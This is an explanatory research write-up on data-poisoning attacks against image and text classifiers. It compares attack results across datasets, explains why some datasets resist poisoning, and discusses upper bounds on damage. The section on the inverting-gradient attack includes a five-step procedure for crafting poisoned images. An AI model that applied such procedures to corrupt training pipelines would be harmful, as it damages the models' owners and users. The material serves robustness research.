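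### Similar attacks, very different datasets

Suya and colleagues (2023) ran the widest search over label-flipped targets. They attacked undefended SVMs and logistic regression models on seven two-class datasets. Three of their four attacks (KKT, min-max and greedy) take a target, and the influence attack does not. For those three, they kept the best result from adaptive targets with errors from 5% to 70%.

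The damage varied by a factor of more than ten across datasets, though the attacks mostly did about equally well on any one dataset. The table gives the best result for an SVM at a poisoning fraction of 3%, with two ratios that the next part explains.

| Dataset | Clean error | Increase in error | Gap ÷ spread | Gap ÷ reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
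| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Filtered Enron is the Enron data without the 3% of emails closest to the clean model's boundary. It has the lowest clean error in the table but is damaged the most, while Adult has by far the highest clean error and is damaged little. Clean error is therefore a poor guide to how easy a dataset is to poison. The results for logistic regression were similar, with increases of 1.8 points on MNIST 1–7, 6.8 on Dogfish and 33.1 on Enron.

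The Dogfish figure covers both the training and test images because the attacks overfitted. The best ones reached 31.8% error on the test images but only 6.5% on the training images. In the earlier experiment by Suya and colleagues, the best of three targets gave an SVM about 11% test error with almost the same number of poisoned points. The wider search for targets may explain part of that difference, but the two experiments may also have differed in the attack and the allowed inputs.

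The agreement between attacks is only limited evidence that the targets were about as good as possible. Three of the attacks used targets produced by label flipping, so all three would miss the best target if label flipping never produces it. The influence attack is a better check because it uses no target, and it did about as well as the others. But it can get stuck at a mediocre solution, so it may have fallen short for a different reason.

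The Enron results also show that some of the attacks were not the best possible, because several did less damage with more poisoned points. Suya and colleagues proved that this never happens with an optimal attack, provided the attacker may also add clean points. Such an attacker can use any extra points to add clean and poisoned data in the proportions already present in the training data, which leaves the trained model unchanged. The attacks that got worse must have missed a better target or a better way of reaching one.

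### Why some datasets resist poisoning

The last column of the table is the ratio given earlier for MNIST 1–7 and Enron, which divides the *gap* between the class averages by the width of the allowed inputs (the *reach*). The other ratio divides the same gap by the *spread*, the standard deviation within the classes along the direction of the clean model's weights. When the gap is large relative to the spread, few clean points lie near the boundary, so moving it a little causes few errors. The attacker also cannot move the boundary much if the gap is large relative to the reach, because they cannot place points far enough out.

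Suya and colleagues worked out the exact optimal attack for a simple case. Each point has one feature, each class is normally distributed with the same variance, and the attacker may use any value from −u to u. The learner minimises the hinge loss, but its weight can only be 1 or −1, so it chooses only where the boundary lies and which side is positive. The optimal poisoned points all lie at −u or u and have the wrong labels.

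In this case the attacker has only two targets to consider, the clean classifier with its boundary shifted as far as possible and the clean classifier reversed. When the class averages are at equal distances from zero, the learner switches to the reversed classifier once

$$\varepsilon\,(1+u) \;\ge\; \text{extra clean loss of the reversed classifier}.$$

The left side is the loss the learner avoids on the poisoned points by reversing. The table applies the paper's formulas to two examples with a spread of 1 and a poisoning fraction of 3%.

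| Class averages | Clean error | Error with the shifted boundary | u needed to reverse the classifier | Error when reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 53 | 84.1% |
| −3 and 3 | 0.13% | 0.32% | 132 | 99.9% |

When u is above the required value, an attacker can reach the reversed classifier, which gets nearly every prediction wrong, and aiming for a shifted boundary instead does less damage. Even the best available target does almost no damage when u is below that value. The right target depends on the allowed inputs as much as on the number of poisoned points.

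Real learners can also change the size of their weights, which makes the switch less abrupt. When Suya and colleagues allowed this, error rose gradually once u was large enough. Very distant poisoned points force the learner to shrink its weights, and a slight movement of the boundary then causes more errors.

One experiment used real images from MNIST 1–7 to test the effect of reach. It widened the range of pixel values that the attacker could use and kept the clean data and clean model the same. Pixel values above 1 are not valid in a real image, so this is only a test of the explanation.

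| Allowed pixel values | Increase in error | Gap ÷ reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2.4 points | 0.23 |
| 0 to 2 | 3.6 points | 0.12 |
| 0 to 3 | 4.9 points | 0.08 |
| 0 to 5 | 7.8 points | 0.05 |
| 0 to 7 | 9.8 points | 0.03 |
| 0 to 10 | 15.6 points | 0.02 |

When poison points can have pixel values up to 5, MNIST 1–7 has the same ratio of gap to reach as Dogfish, and poisoning does almost the same damage to both. This is good evidence that reach matters, because the experiment left the clean data unchanged.

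The ratio of gap to spread seems to matter separately from the ratio of gap to reach. In another experiment, Suya and colleagues repeatedly replaced digits far from the boundary with copies of digits near it. This lowered the ratio of gap to spread from 6.25 to 4.55, and the damage rose to 8.1 points. The ratio of gap to reach also fell, to 0.12, but when they had widened the pixel range to get the same 0.12, the damage was only 3.6 points. Enron also supports this conclusion. Two filters raised its ratio of gap to reach from 0.01 to 0.11, close to half that of MNIST 1–7, yet the attacks still did 25.6 points of damage.

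The ratios are less reliable for comparing different kinds of learner. By these ratios, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 should be harder to poison than a small convolutional network on MNIST, but in published results gradient cancelling does more damage to the ResNet-18 (13.7 points, against 9.6). Adult fits the pattern only if the calculation excludes test points that the clean model gets wrong. Including them lowers its ratio of gap to spread from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's.

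Researchers should therefore test an attack on more than one dataset. A new way of choosing targets might add only a point of damage on MNIST 1–7, where little damage may be possible with valid images, but much more on a dataset whose classes overlap. The ratios do not show how much damage is possible, because Suya and colleagues fitted them to the results of existing attacks rather than to the true worst case.

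### The distance to the upper bound

An upper bound on the damage would help show whether better targets remain to be found. Suya and colleagues computed one for two datasets, using a method that Steinhardt and colleagues introduced in 2017 along with the original min-max attack. For an SVM with penalty strength λ, the bound is

$$L(\hat\theta; D_c) \;\le\; \min_\theta \Bigl[\, L(\theta; D_c) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y) + \tfrac{(1+\varepsilon)\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \Bigr].$$

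Here $F$ is again the set of points the attacker may use. The reasoning is the same as for the earlier limit on clean loss, except that the retrained model is compared with whichever model gives the lowest limit, rather than with the clean model. That model has to fit the clean data well without fitting any allowed point too badly. As before, a limit on the average hinge loss is also a limit on the error rate.

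Suya and colleagues ran the search for 30,000 steps, alternating between finding the worst allowed point and adjusting the rival model's weights. The results are for a poisoning fraction of 3%.

| Dataset | Clean error | Error under the best attack | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 3.6% | 20.1% |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 8.7% | 34.9% |

Much better targets could exist within these gaps, but the gaps are not evidence that they do. The bound limits the learner's loss, and a model can have a high loss without making many mistakes. Correctly classified points with a margin below 1 add to the loss, and a badly misclassified point adds more than 1 but counts as only one error.

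The learner may also incur much of the loss on the poisoned points, which doesn't help the attacker. In the four-place example, with features kept within the clean range and a 3% poisoning fraction, the best rival is the clean model itself. Its worst loss on an allowed point is 2, so the bound is 0.03 × 2 = 6%. But any linear model without an intercept that misclassifies one of the four places also misclassifies the opposite one, so it has at least 50% error and a clean loss of at least 0.5. The attacker can't reach any such model, so the true worst error is 0% and the whole 6% comes from loss on the poisoned points.

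The bound is only approximate for test error, because it limits the loss on the training data and assumes the model does about equally well on new data. That assumption is doubtful for Dogfish, where the attacks produced nearly five times as much error on the test images as on the training images. An attacker could in principle exceed the bound on the test set by exploiting overfitting.

The calculation also doesn't produce a target, because the model it finds does well even against the worst poisoned points, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants. Researchers could narrow the gap from below by finding a more damaging target and the points that lead to it, or from above by bounding errors directly instead of loss. Until then, the best known attack on MNIST 1–7 could be nearly optimal or do only a small fraction of the possible damage.

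For neural networks, the available guarantees are even looser. Suya and colleagues cite an enhanced version of the voting defence Deep Partition Aggregation, with CIFAR-10 split into 500 parts. At a poisoning fraction of 0.5%, it guarantees no accuracy, although at 3% gradient cancelling did only about 14 points of damage to an undefended network. The guarantee assumes that one poisoned point is enough to control a whole model in the vote, and it treats each test image as if the attacker could target only that image.

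### Attacks that do not fix a target

An attack can do severe damage without choosing a target in advance. The metagradient attack lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by about 14 points by replacing images once, before training. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) reduced a CIFAR-10 network to chance level (10% accuracy) with poisoned images making up only 1% of each training batch, but its attacker can add new images at every step of training.

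The idea comes from distributed learning, where many computers calculate gradients and send them to a central learner. A malicious computer can send any vector it likes, which is enough to ruin the model. Bouaziz and colleagues asked whether an attacker who can send only images could do the same. At each step, their attacker does the following:

1. Read the model's current weights.
2. Use a separate sample of similar data to estimate the gradient of the clean batch.
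3. Calculate a harmful gradient.
4. Adjust a set of images until their gradient is as close as possible to the harmful one, keeping every pixel valid.
5. Add those images to the batch that the learner is about to use.

The most effective harmful gradient came from an earlier attack called *Little is Enough*. The attacker aims for $g - z\sigma$, where $g$ is the estimated clean gradient and $\sigma$ lists how much each of its entries varies between examples. The attacker chooses the number $z$ to disturb the learner's combined gradient as much as possible.

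The result depended heavily on how the learner trained. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent and 1% of images poisoned, *Little is Enough* made training diverge in three of four runs. Two other attacks, which used gradients opposite to the clean gradient or at right angles to it, at most slowed training slightly at that share. With Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update, none of the attacks reduced this network's accuracy to chance level. Even when 20% of each batch was poisoned, *Little is Enough* only lowered the best validation accuracy from 67.1% to 62.1%, although the network took 22 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy instead of 4. Vision transformers trained with Adam did fall to chance level under the other two attacks, but only with a much larger share of poisoned images.

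A learner can also limit the damage by keeping the weights from its best epoch. The attack weakened as the allowed images became more restricted, and was weakest when they had to stay close to real ones.

The attacker's access to training makes these results hard to compare with results from attacks that choose a target. The attacker sees the current weights and knows the update rule, but does not see the clean batch. Bouaziz and colleagues call this threat model impractical for now. The 1% is also a share of each batch, not a limit on the number of different poisoned images. If the attacker made new images at every step, the total over the full 50 epochs would be about half the size of the clean training set. An attacker who adds points only once has to choose a single set that works throughout training.

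The reachability threshold τ concerns a fixed dataset and a model at which the total gradient is zero. It does not apply to an attack like this, in which the data keep changing and the model may never converge. The collapse at 1% is therefore not evidence that a fixed set of poisoned images of that size could produce the same weights.

Valid images can produce gradients harmful enough to ruin a network, at least when the attacker can adapt the images to the network's current weights. An attacker can easily make a model with chance-level accuracy by setting its weights to zero, so the hard part is finding such a model that training on a fixed set of poisoned points can produce.

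An experimenter could look for such targets among the checkpoints that the network passes through during the step-by-step attack, before the network collapses. Gradient cancelling, with a fixed 1% of valid images, could target each checkpoint and, for comparison, a corrupted model with the same accuracy. If targeting the checkpoints did more damage after retraining, the step-by-step attack would be a useful source of targets. If neither kind of target did much damage, the cause could be the loss of repeated access to training or a weakness in gradient cancelling. Running the metagradient attack with the same images and limits would help separate these two causes. Bouaziz and colleagues did not run this comparison, and they left attacks with fewer interventions to future work.
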